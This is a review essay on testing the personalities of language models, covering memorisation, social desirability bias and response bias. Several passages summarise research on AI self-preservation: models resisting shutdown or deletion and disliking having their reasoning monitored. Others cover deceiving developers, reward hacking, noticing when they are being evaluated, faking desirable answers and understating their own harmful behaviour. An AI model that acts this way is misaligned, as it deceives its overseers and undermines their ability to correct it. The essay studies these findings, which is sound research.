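In *ChatGPT as Research Scientist*, Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on known and unknown findings about people. For the known findings, they used four gender stereotypes that earlier researchers had measured in large collections of text, such as a stronger association of women with home and men with work. They asked the models to estimate how closely pairs of words are associated in the culture. Both models reproduced the direction of all four stereotypes but not their relative size. The home and work stereotype was the strongest of the four in the earlier research, at 0.94, but the weakest in both models' estimates, at 0.40 and 0.45. The models therefore seem to have learned the direction of the stereotypes without memorizing the published figures.

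The unknown findings came from a survey of 2.3 million people in 34 countries, which first appeared online after the models' training data ended. It measured attitudes to sexuality and age, and stereotypes about gender and science. It measured each explicitly, from what people said, and implicitly, usually from how quickly they sorted words or pictures. The two models made 60 predictions of how the countries would differ.

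GPT-4's predictions correlated 0.71 with the countries' explicit attitudes to sexuality, but only 0.15 with their implicit ones. For age, the correlations were −0.40 (explicit) and −0.12 (implicit), and for the gender stereotypes they ranged from −0.42 to 0.05. GPT-3.5 also succeeded only on explicit attitudes to sexuality, with a correlation of 0.60. Lehr and colleagues concluded that the models were poor at predicting new patterns.

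GPT-4's predictions for explicit and implicit attitudes to sexuality correlated 0.95 with each other, as highly as repeated predictions of the same measure. GPT-4 was probably basing both on one general picture of which countries are more accepting of gay people, which predicted what people say well but how fast they react poorly. That picture could come from older surveys. Lehr and colleagues checked web searches and books and found that attitudes to sexuality were probably better covered in the training data than the other two topics. The main pattern in a dataset can be widely known even if the dataset is unpublished.

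Failure is also hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do at the same task. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a 2025 review of 53 studies that compared models with human participants. Only one of the studies had tested a model's predictions on new scenarios against people's predictions of the same data. That study, by Hewitt and colleagues, covered 70 survey experiments. The model's predicted effects correlated about 0.85 with the real ones but were too large on average.

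The lack of new scenarios matters because researchers usually check a model on old studies so that they can use it for new ones. Hullman and colleagues explain that this requires "no training leakage", meaning that none of the scenarios of interest, old or new, were in the training data. Suppose a model gives the human answer on 90% of the scenarios in its training data and on 60% of others. A researcher who checks it on 40 familiar scenarios and 10 unfamiliar ones will find an accuracy of (40 × 0.90 + 10 × 0.60)/50 = 84%, and will expect similar accuracy in a new experiment, where it would be only about 60%.

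### Evidence against simple recall

Models have nevertheless predicted answers that did not exist when they were trained. In a study published in the journal *iScience* in August 2026, Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy had GPT-4 write two personality questionnaires, one from the DSM-5, the manual psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, and one from an astrology textbook. The statements included "often suspects others' motives" and "finds it easy to trust people". GPT-4 then predicted the average answer to each statement and the correlations between statements, before 600 people filled in the questionnaires. Monsa told The Jerusalem Post that the model could not have had access to the answers because the questionnaires did not exist on the internet.

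According to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore*, GPT-4's predicted averages correlated 0.71 with the real ones for the DSM-5 questionnaire and 0.85 for the astrology questionnaire. Its predicted correlations between statements correlated 0.74 and 0.69 with the real ones, respectively. GPT-4 cannot have recalled these results. It may have drawn on what it knew about similar statements, since psychologists have been asking people about trust and suspicion for decades, but applying old findings to new sentences is a form of inference.

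The averages may have been fairly easy to predict from how good each statement sounds, because most people accept flattering statements and reject ones that describe serious problems. The correlations between statements are harder to predict, but Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues found with workplace surveys that much of the pattern can follow from what the statements mean.

Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, compared models with people, which most studies don't do. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus predicted the correlations between pairs of items better than the vast majority of laypeople and academic experts did. But the item pairs came from the existing psychological literature, so published data could have helped the models. The result shows how well the models know these correlations, but the newly written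 questionnaires are better evidence that this knowledge extends beyond published items.

Hullman and colleagues describe a study of 156 experiments that also counts against the idea that models reproduce stored findings. Models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people were significant in the models. A model that recalled the published results would have reproduced these null results too. The models more likely answered according to what sounded plausible. Their answers also tend to vary less than people's, so even a small difference can reach significance.

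The other is a direct test of memory. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could reanalyse the data of 180 published studies, and had to rule out that it already knew the results. They gave it only each paper's reference and main claim, and asked whether it knew the paper and what the main statistic was. The model reported knowing 14 of the 180 papers. The researchers converted the statistics to a standard measure of effect size, in which 1 means two groups differ by one standard deviation. None of the recalled values came within 0.20 of the published one.

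This is good evidence that the model had not memorised the numbers, but the prompt told it not to guess and let it answer "unknown". In the survey experiment described earlier, some models gave figures only after the researchers had removed that option. A model also does not need exact figures to reproduce a published pattern on a questionnaire if it knows, for example, that extraverted people report more cheerfulness. Holtdirk and colleagues themselves warn that exposure to a study can have subtler effects than recall of its results. A model can also have a poor memory for 180 ordinary papers, all from 2009 to 2018, and still remember a famous inventory well. Han and colleagues found that GPT-5 had memorised much of the Big Five Inventory.

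Recall of stored answers is therefore too narrow to explain most of what models do on these tests. Inference can explain much more, including success on new items.

### Predicting people and having a trait

A model can predict how anxious people will answer a questionnaire without being anxious, just as an insurer can predict how often young men will crash their cars without being a reckless driver. The model's prediction is right if it matches how anxious people actually answer, but a trait score is meant to describe the model itself, so only the model's own behaviour can show whether the score is right.

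GPT-4 predicted people's average answers to the astrology questionnaire better than their average answers to the DSM-5 questionnaire. Yet in the same study, according to TechRadar, the astrology items were less consistent with one another and did not form the groups that the textbook's theory implied. So accurate predictions of people's answers did not mean that the questionnaire measured the intended traits, even in people. Monsa and colleagues likewise cautioned that predicting averages does not show that a questionnaire measures differences between individuals.

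Some researchers report a model's own traits alongside its ability to simulate people. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* (2025) concludes that GPT-4o has human-like personality traits, including emotional stability and respect for social norms. It also reports that GPT-4o can simulate samples that reproduce known differences between men and women and between academic fields. The simulation isn't evidence that GPT-4o has the traits, because it shows only what the model has learned about these groups.

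Simulating people and measuring a model's own character also have different standards of success. Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026), in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, argue that simulated respondents must produce plausible scores and also reproduce the variability of human answers and the relations among traits. They compared GPT's answers to a GPT-written Big Five questionnaire with those of 111 Italian students and describe the evidence as cautionary. A match with the students would be irrelevant to a claim about the model's own character. As models get better at predicting people, their predictions should become more alike, because they are all approaching the same human data. Their dispositions may still differ, and a personality test for models would have to detect those differences.

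### When a description becomes a disposition

This distinction is harder to maintain when the training data describes AI systems. An assistant writes by predicting what an AI assistant would write next. If it has learned from the training data that AI systems deceive people, it can predict deceptive text and so deceive people itself. Its knowledge about AI systems is then also a cause of its own behavior.

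Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training small models (6.9 billion parameters) from scratch on different descriptions of AI. The models trained on about 550 billion tokens of mostly the same text. For one model, the researchers filtered out most of the material about AI. For two others, they added synthetic news articles, stories, research papers and other documents about AI, which made up about 1% of the text. In one set, AI systems faced with a high-stakes choice acted in a *misaligned* way, for instance by deceiving their developers or avoiding shutdown, while in the other set they made the responsible choice.

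The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. They had written documents to match 2,671 of these and held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would carry over. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before it had any training as an assistant.

| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-back scenarios |
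|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The misaligned examples made a difference only on scenarios like those in the documents, as expected if the model had learned about particular situations. The aligned examples reduced misaligned choices almost as much on the held-back scenarios (34 points) as on the others (36 points), so the model trained on them had learned something more general. But all the scenarios had the same two-option format, so it may have learned only a habit of choosing the responsible-sounding option.

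The effect of the aligned examples also survived later training. After the same assistant training for all the models, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with aligned examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model with misaligned examples now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so the misaligned examples had no lasting effect in the direction they described.

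Tice and colleagues describe their scenarios as a measure of how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. They did not observe the models acting over long tasks, which models this small cannot do, and they lacked the resources to repeat the training runs and see how much the results vary by chance.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, found that training a model on a description of what "I" refers to can change its choices, even if the description mentions no choices. They further trained five open models on 1,200 short questions and answers about what "I" means. Depending on the version, "I" was the file of trained parameters, the running process, the whole family of models, the model's goal or its preferences. They removed from the training text anything that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgement, and had another model check the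 result.

They then presented a proposal to end one of these five things while keeping the rest. Each version rejected the proposal to end what it had learned to call "I" more often than the original models did. The increase was 52 percentage points for the running process, 45 for the parameters, 27 for the model family, 24 for the preferences and 8 for the goal. Resistance to the other proposals mostly fell, so the training had not made the models more protective in general. The versions that identified with their parameters accepted being shut down and replaced by an identical copy 74% of the time, but by an unrelated model only 18% of the time. The original models accepted the copy 47% of the time and the unrelated model 58% of the time.

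The new training text contained no such preferences, so the models cannot have recalled them from it, but they may have inferred them. A model that has learned "I end when these parameters no longer exist" has also learned, from many stories and arguments, that people and fictional machines usually try not to end. If it reliably combines these two ideas, it has a disposition that works by inference, so evidence of inference would not rule out a disposition. But Hao and Ho recorded choices among labelled options in imagined situations, so we don't know whether the models would resist a real deletion.

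A model's stated preferences can change more than its conduct. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes how Chua and colleagues trained models on text that described them as conscious. The models then expressed sadness about being shut down, a dislike of having their reasoning monitored and a wish for lasting memory, although none of these were in the training text. They remained cooperative and helpful on practical tasks. A questionnaire about these preferences would have shown a large change that a user giving the models ordinary work might barely have noticed.

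The reverse can happen too. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of *reward hacking* by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The models in the study went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. Ordinary safety training made them behave well in chat-like prompts but not when they were carrying out tasks, so a chat-based test would have missed the problem. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the link between reward hacking and being bad, which suggests that the models' behaviour elsewhere depended partly on what they had learned about the meaning of reward hacking.

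These experiments mean that a researcher cannot dismiss a trait score just because the trait appears in the training data. As with Cronbach and Meehl's coached pupils, the score's validity depends on whether conduct changed along with the answers. Published claims that chatbots are agreeable could in principle make later chatbots more agreeable, and a questionnaire that detected this would be correct. But such claims probably make up far less of the training data than the 1% that Tice and colleagues added, and a separate experiment would be needed to show that they affect conduct at all.

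## Recognising the test and giving the desirable answer

A model can produce a flattering profile without having memorised any test items. It only has to recognise that the questions belong to a personality test and give the answers that people admire. Psychologists call the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good *social desirability bias*. A model can show this bias without wanting to impress anyone, because its training text contains many people presenting themselves well and its later training rewarded replies that people approved of.

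A habit of looking good on tests, unlike a memorised answer, should persist when the questions are reworded. The habit is harder to distinguish from a helpful character instilled by training, because both produce a flattering profile. To tell them apart, researchers can vary how much the questions look like a test. The habit should weaken when nothing suggests a test, while a real character should produce the same score either way and also show in the model's ordinary work.

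### Scores that rise with the number of questions

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, varied how many test items a model saw at once. They took a 100-item Big Five inventory from the IPIP, with ratings from 1 to 5, and put between 1 and 20 items in each prompt. Each batch went into a new session, so the model never saw the other batches. Twenty items together are easier to recognise as a personality test than one item alone.

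The table shows GPT-4's average scores. The last column divides the change by the standard deviation of people's scores.

| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

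All five traits moved in the desirable direction, by 1.20 standard deviations on average, which on a normal curve would take an average person to about the 88th percentile. Of the eight models, GPT-4 moved the most. Its scores shifted by 1.06 standard deviations as the number of items per prompt rose from 1 to 10, compared with 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. Cronbach's alpha was above 0.8 for each trait, so checking reliability alone would not have revealed the problem.

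The researchers also tested whether the models could recognise the source of the questions. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, PaLM 2 55% and GPT-3.5 45%. The two models with the largest shifts were among the best at recognising the test, but GPT-3.5, which recognised it least often, shifted more than Claude 3 Haiku (0.48 against 0.29). A model that can identify the survey when asked may also not do so when it is only answering the questions.

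Better evidence came from telling GPT-4 in the prompt that it was completing a Big Five personality survey. Telling it this alongside one item moved its scores about as far as showing it five items without telling it.

### What the controls rule out

Salecha and colleagues paraphrased the items by hand and found a similar bias, so the effect does not depend on stored answers to particular sentences. Salecha told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that they did this because the models might have recognised exact phrases from their training data. Paraphrasing does not rule out the influence of more general knowledge, since a paraphrased Big Five item still looks like a Big Five item. Salecha and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest on popular tests and may not occur with constructs that are rarer in the training data or that people judge less.

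Shuffling all the items, or only those within each trait, made little difference either, so the published order does not explain the bias. The bias also persisted at temperatures from 0 to 1.2, which means it does not depend on how random the sampling is.

Reversing every item tests whether the models were simply agreeing more as the prompts grew longer. If they were, the shift on most traits should have changed direction, because agreement with a reversed item lowers the score. Instead GPT-4's average shift shrank to 0.54 standard deviations and stayed in the desirable direction. With every item forward-keyed, it was 1.15. Suppose the shift is the sum of a desirability effect, which is the same in both versions, and an agreement effect, which changes sign. The desirability effect is then the average of the two figures:

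(1.15 + 0.54)/2 ≈ 0.85

That leaves about 0.3 for agreement. The estimate is rough, partly because the reversed items contained negations and a model that misreads some of them will also show a smaller shift.

These controls do not rule out the influence of a model's own earlier answers. A model that answers twenty items in one reply continues from those answers, as GPT-3 did with the response memory that Miotto and colleagues gave it, so one agreeable answer may lead to more. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar influence on behaviour, with several models seldom giving in to a user's opinion when their questionnaire answers were visible in the same conversation, but often doing so in a separate one. Earlier answers cannot explain why a label changed GPT-4's reply to a single item, but they may explain part of the further rise with longer batches.

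### Which score is the distorted one?

Calling the shift a bias implies that single-item scores are closer to the truth. GPT-4's single-item averages were all between 2.87 and 3.64, near the midpoint of the scale. A model that chose the middle option because it had no basis for an answer would also score near the midpoint.

In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o1-mini screening tests for anxiety, depression, alcohol use and lifestyle. Each model answered every test 100 times with the items presented one at a time and 100 times with the whole questionnaire presented at once. The models consistently gave healthier answers when they saw the whole questionnaire, and average depression and anxiety scores fell by up to 11.9 points, or 1.3 human standard deviations. The smaller models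 shifted more on the mental health tests and the larger reasoning models more on the lifestyle tests, so the bias does not simply grow with model size.

O'Malley concludes that the models under-report stigmatised symptoms when they detect an evaluation. But a score that fell by 11.9 points must have started at 11.9 or higher, and clinicians commonly treat 10 or more on either test as a sign of a possible disorder. The single items are unlikely to have uncovered a real depression or anxiety disorder in a chatbot. The experiment is good evidence that the score depends on how much of the test the model is shown, but it is not clear that either score reflects honest answers.

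### When the test has a purpose

People distort their answers more when a job depends on them. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in seven models, including Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. For each of the three Dark Triad traits, the models answered about 1,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The baseline prompt promised that the answers were private and that nobody would judge or score them. Other prompts described an assessment for a job or a court, without telling the models how to answer.

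When the job was at a psychological treatment centre, all seven models scored lower on psychopathy than at baseline, and most also scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism. A court assessment of readiness to return to society had smaller and less consistent effects. When the job was a senior post that involved decisions harming employees, most models scored higher on Machiavellianism and narcissism. The models' answers therefore followed what the assessor seemed to be looking for, not just what people generally admire.

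Memory of the items cannot explain these changes, because the items were the same under every prompt. But a prompt that places the model in a selection process also gives it the role of an applicant, so it may answer as a sensible applicant would, and those answers may be poor evidence about the model itself. Popa and colleagues also used only one wording for each situation, and details such as the healthcare setting may have separately affected the answers.

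Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how far models can distort their scores on a Big Five test when told to. Nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families each played 50 personas with known trait levels and answered twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. With ordinary rating scales, scores shifted significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait.

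Their measure of the shift is

*d* = average change across personas / standard deviation of those changes

This unit differs from the human standard deviations that Salecha and colleagues used. If 50 personas each rise by about 0.5 points and the rises have a standard deviation of 0.1, *d* is 5, even though half a point is less than one human standard deviation on most Big Five scales. A large *d* means that nearly all the personas moved in the same direction, but they may not have moved far.

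Okada and colleagues then arranged the same 60 statements in 30 pairs, each matching two almost equally desirable statements about different traits, and the model had to say which was more accurate. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. A respondent can't look better by choosing between two equally desirable statements, so the result supports the view that desirability caused most of the original shift. The pairs recovered the personas' intended traits somewhat less well, though they also collected half as many answers. The study shows that the models can fake when told to, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in an ordinary test.

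### An admired person or a good assistant

A flattering profile can also come from a character that training instilled, and newer models' scores give some support to this idea. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports Big Five Inventory averages from 20 runs per model alongside human data:

| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People (standard deviation) |
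|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 (0.66) |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 (0.73) |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 (0.90) |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 (0.72) |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 (0.88) |

GPT-5 scores 1.56 human standard deviations above the human average on conscientiousness and 1.06 below it on neuroticism, but its extraversion is about average. A model that always gave the most desirable answer should score high on extraversion too, as GPT-4 did when it was given many items at once. GPT-5's profile looks more like that of a diligent, calm assistant. Training may have given it that character, or it may have learned that an assistant should describe itself this way.

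Comparing models' questionnaire answers with their replies to everyday queries can help show whether instruction tuning has changed their character in general. Song, Choi and colleagues compared four open models before and after tuning. Questionnaire scores for socially valued traits and values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the probability of giving everyday replies that express them rose in only 7 and fell in 5. If tuning had made the models kinder across the board, their replies should have changed as consistently as their questionnaire answers.

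Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* describes a study, published in *Scientific Reports* in autumn 2026, that compared 70 people with seven models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemini 2.5. Each model described itself in German ten times, on rating scales and in answers to open questions. The models gave fairly stable profiles and presented themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did. Human judges who read the written answers also rated the models higher on every trait, so the favourable picture is not confined to rating scales. But the written answers were still self-descriptions, and the study had no condition in which the questions looked less like a test. It therefore cannot show whether the models have a good character or only present themselves well.

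*Estudo revela que ChatGPT e Gemini podem ter "dupla personalidade"* (França, 2026) reports that the other study, in *Royal Society Open Science*, found that chatbots' traits changed with the language of the prompt. This makes it hard to report one fixed personality per model. Speakers of different languages may admire different traits, and a model may have learned each group's preferences. The training text also differs between languages, and a translated item may not mean quite the same as the original. To test whether learned preferences explain the change, researchers could have speakers of each language rate how desirable the items are and check whether the model's scores follow the ratings. Both journal studies used older models, so their results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

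### Recognising a test and expecting to be judged

Concluding that a question looks like part of a test is different from concluding that someone is evaluating you. A student who works through an old exam at home recognises the questions without expecting a mark. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) has graders record these two conclusions separately when they read a model's reasoning. When Salecha and colleagues had models identify a personality survey, they measured only whether the models recognised the kind of question. Their explanation of the bias towards desirable answers also requires that recognising the survey makes the models answer as if someone were judging them.

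Some models remark on being judged. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), models playing assigned characters answered a series of test scenarios. One sceptical character called the series a "lightning round" and later speculated that the evaluator was checking whether its advice changed between scenarios. Such remarks became more frequent as the conversation went on. The researchers had described the most suspicious character as wary of exploitation, so its suspicion may have been part of the role. They also ran each item only once per character.

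*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* cites earlier studies that found language models can tell evaluations from ordinary use. Personality questionnaires are much easier to recognise than realistic tasks, so researchers should expect models to identify them. Researchers can separately measure how much recognising a test changes the models' answers by giving the same items with and without signs of a test.

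A model that gives flattering answers may not be hiding anything. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' reports about their own harmful behaviour with what they did. The reports were too favourable, with an average bias of −0.19 that reached −0.42 on one benchmark. Asking about a generic subject instead of the model itself removed most of the understatement, as one would expect if the models were protecting their image. The study also used a *list experiment*, which makes embarrassing admissions safer for people by asking only how many statements on a list are true, not which ones. It did not help with the models for which direct questions had failed. Those models may have had little knowledge of their own behaviour to conceal. If so, removing the pressure to look good would make their scores less flattering but no more accurate.

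## Answer-format effects and missing trait structure

A model may also tend to choose high numbers on a rating scale, or the option labelled B, whatever the question says. Psychologists call this a *response bias*. It can produce a personality score even when the model has no knowledge of the test and no sense of which answers look good. Researchers can detect it with reverse-keyed items, because a respondent with a strong trait answers these in the opposite direction from forward-keyed items, while one with a strong response bias answers both in the same direction.

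### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treat each answer as a trait plus a response bias plus noise. For respondent *i* and item *j*,

*x*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *k*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *m*) + *b*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a five-point scale), and *θ* is the respondent's trait level on the same scale. The keying *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias *b* is positive if the respondent tends to choose high numbers and negative if they tend to choose low ones, and *ε* is noise.

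Over many items the noise nearly averages out. The respondent's average raw answer to the forward-keyed items, *F*, and to the reverse-keyed items, *R*, are then

*F* = *θ* + *b*

*R* = 2*m* − *θ* + *b*

The trait raises one average and lowers the other, while the bias raises both. Subtracting the equations removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

*θ* = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2

*b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*

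Suppose a model's answers average 3.8 on the forward-keyed extraversion items and 2.8 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its trait estimate is 3 + (3.8 − 2.8)/2 = 3.5, and its bias is (3.8 + 2.8)/2 − 3 = 0.3. The extraversion score would be 3.8 using only the forward-keyed items and 6 − 2.8 = 3.2 using only the reverse-keyed items, a gap of 0.6, or twice the bias.

Some real models are much more extreme. Five of the 56 that Meyer and colleagues tested, including Llama 3.2 1B and Ministral 8B, gave the same number for all 300 items of the IPIP-NEO-300. If that number was 4, then *F* and *R* are both 4, the trait estimate is exactly 3 and the bias is 1. The neuroticism scale has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, so the ordinary score would be (33 × 4 + 27 × 2)/60 = 3.10, which looks like an average person's score. A researcher could report the same model as anxious by using only the forward-keyed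 items, which would give 4, or as calm by using only the reverse-keyed items, which would give 2.

To find out what makes respondents differ from one another, Meyer and colleagues look at the correlation between *F* and *R* across all of them. Let the trait have variance *σ*²_θ and the bias *σ*²_b, and assume that the two are unrelated. Both averages then have variance *σ*²_θ + *σ*²_b, and their covariance is *σ*²_b − *σ*²_θ, so the correlation is

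*ρ* = (*σ*²_b − *σ*²_θ)/(*σ*²_b + *σ*²_θ)

Adding 1 to both sides gives 1 + *ρ* = 2*σ*²_b/(*σ*²_b + *σ*²_θ). Half of this is the bias's share of the variance:

bias share = *σ*²_b/(*σ*²_θ + *σ*²_b) = (1 + *ρ*)/2

If respondents differ only in the trait, *ρ* is −1 and the bias share is 0, whereas both are 1 if respondents differ only in bias. Any noise left in the averages pulls *ρ* towards 0 and the share towards one half, which would make people and models look more alike than they are.

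### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO-300 to 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 commercial ones, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. Each model answered without a persona, at temperature zero, with each item in a separate prompt. The researchers compared the results with answers from 20,993 people. The table shows the correlation between the forward and reverse averages.

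| Trait | All 56 models | Without the five constant models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.73 | 0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | 0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | 0.81 | 0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | 0.59 | −0.82 |

People who agree that they worry a lot tend to disagree that they keep their cool, but models that give a high number to one of these statements tend to give a high number to both. For neuroticism, the bias share is (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84% among the models and (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9% among the people. Across the five traits, it ranges from 81% to 90% for models and from 9% to 16% for people. Leaving out the five constant models lowers the models' range only to about 78% to 87%.

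These percentages describe differences between respondents. When two of these models answer the neuroticism items differently, the usual reason is that one tends to choose higher numbers. The percentages do not describe individual scores, so they do not mean that 84% of GPT-5.4's neuroticism score is bias.

Larger open models had only slightly less bias, and the relation with size was not statistically significant for any trait. The commercial models had less bias. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice the human median on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few to draw separate conclusions from, and the strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of them, so the bias share among leading models could be well below 81%.

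Some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones. Training that rewards agreeable replies does not explain this bias, because it should push them all the same way. Tests with yes-or-no questions show similar variety. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no", and cites a 2025 study by Braun in which models classifying legal texts in English leaned towards "no". Social desirability does not fit either, because a model answering so as to appear calm would reject "I worry about things" and accept "I keep my cool", which would show up in the trait estimate. Meyer and colleagues leave the cause of the bias open.

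### Why a biased test can look reliable

Response bias can also inflate Cronbach's alpha. After the usual reversal of scores, a forward-keyed item measures *θ* + *b* and a reverse-keyed item measures *θ* − *b*, where *θ* is the trait and *b* is the bias. Two items with the same keying therefore have a covariance of *σ*²_θ + *σ*²_b, and two with opposite keying have a covariance of *σ*²_θ − *σ*²_b. Bias therefore raises alpha just as a trait would if every item is forward-keyed, but it nearly cancels out if the keying is balanced.

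Meyer and colleagues checked this with 29 instruments, counting each trait or subscale separately. Five were the Big Five scales, and the other 24 came from a set of risk-taking questionnaires and tasks that 1,507 people had completed. In the tasks, respondents chose between gambles. Keying applies here too, because the risky gamble can be option A or option B. A respondent who likes risk will switch letters to choose the risky gamble, while one who favours the letter B will choose B wherever the risky gamble appears.

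Among the models, the average correlation between items fell as the share of reverse-keyed items rose (a correlation of −0.95). On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the items correlated 0.61 on average and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which a researcher would ordinarily report as excellent. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero. Human answers also became less consistent as the share of reverse-keyed items rose, but the relation was much weaker (−0.41), and people still answered balanced instruments consistently.

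Alpha fell to −0.52 on one of the tasks. The model predicts a negative alpha when there is almost no trait variance. Ten items, five of each keying, form 20 pairs with the same keying and 25 with opposite keying, so with no trait variance the average covariance is (20 − 25)/45 × *σ*²_b, or about −0.11*σ*²_b.

The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 whether or not the models saw earlier items, whether the researchers used the written answers or the probabilities, and whether the scale ran forwards or backwards. Trouble with the word "not" cannot explain the Big Five result, because leaving out reverse-keyed items that contained a negation hardly changed the correlations between forward and reverse averages. However, many of the 29 instruments are subscales of the same few questionnaires, so they are less varied than they may appear.

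A high alpha for a language model means little unless the researcher reports how many items were reverse-keyed. The same problem affects tasks, which researchers often recommend as an alternative to questionnaires. A model that always picks the second gamble will look like a consistent risk-taker if the second gamble is always the risky one.

### What this implies about recall

A memorised scoring key would produce a very different pattern. Suppose one model uses the key to look as extraverted as possible and another uses it to look as introverted as possible. The first answers 5 to every forward-keyed item and 1 to every reverse-keyed item, for a trait estimate of 5. The second does the opposite, for a trait estimate of 1. Both have a bias of 0. Models that differed only in their trait estimates would have a correlation of −1 between their forward and reverse averages, but the observed correlations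 are strongly positive. Neither recall of the key nor correct inference from what the items mean can therefore explain most of the differences between the models tested.

This fits the earlier evidence that models often do not use what they know. Han and colleagues found that most of the models they tested could score BFI-44 items quite accurately when asked. If the models Meyer and colleagues tested have similar knowledge of the IPIP-NEO-300, that knowledge has little effect on how their ordinary answers differ.

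But the correlation cannot detect what all the models have in common. If every model's agreeableness rose by one point, every forward average would rise by one and every reverse average would fall by one, and the correlation between them would stay the same. A profile shared by all models could still come from recall, from inference or from similar training. In this study, most trait estimates were near the midpoint, so there was little shared profile to explain. However, each item had its own prompt. Salecha and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores were also close to the midpoint under this condition and became flattering only when it was given many items together.

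One result suggests that knowledge of a test may affect a model's answers. The average size of the bias was 0.30 on the personality scales and 0.51 on the risk instruments. Meyer and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more about personality tests, including how people typically answer them. If so, recall would make a model's answers more orderly and its scores look more like those of a respondent with a trait. But the instruments also differ in format and subject, and the researchers did not measure what each model knew about them. A better test would compare a famous and an obscure personality inventory with the same rating scale and the same balance of keying.

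### Small changes to the prompt

Parts of a prompt that are unrelated to the trait can affect the answer, and response bias is only one example. In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked 17 models whether they agreed with 693 statements from 39 instruments. Falcon-7B always gave a usable reply when the prompt ended with "Answer:" and a line break, but never when a space replaced the line break. Across models, trivial changes of this kind left 60% to 88% of answers the same on average, depending on the change. GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, was less affected but still kept only 88% to 95% of its answers.

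These figures do not show whether the unwanted changes are large compared with the differences a researcher wants to measure. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, made that comparison with 13 open models of up to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model five different personas, which are supposed to affect the answers. They also used five equivalent versions each of the persona wording, the instructions, the item wording and the option symbols (such as 1 to 5 or A to E), which makes 5⁴ = 625 equivalent prompts for every item and persona.

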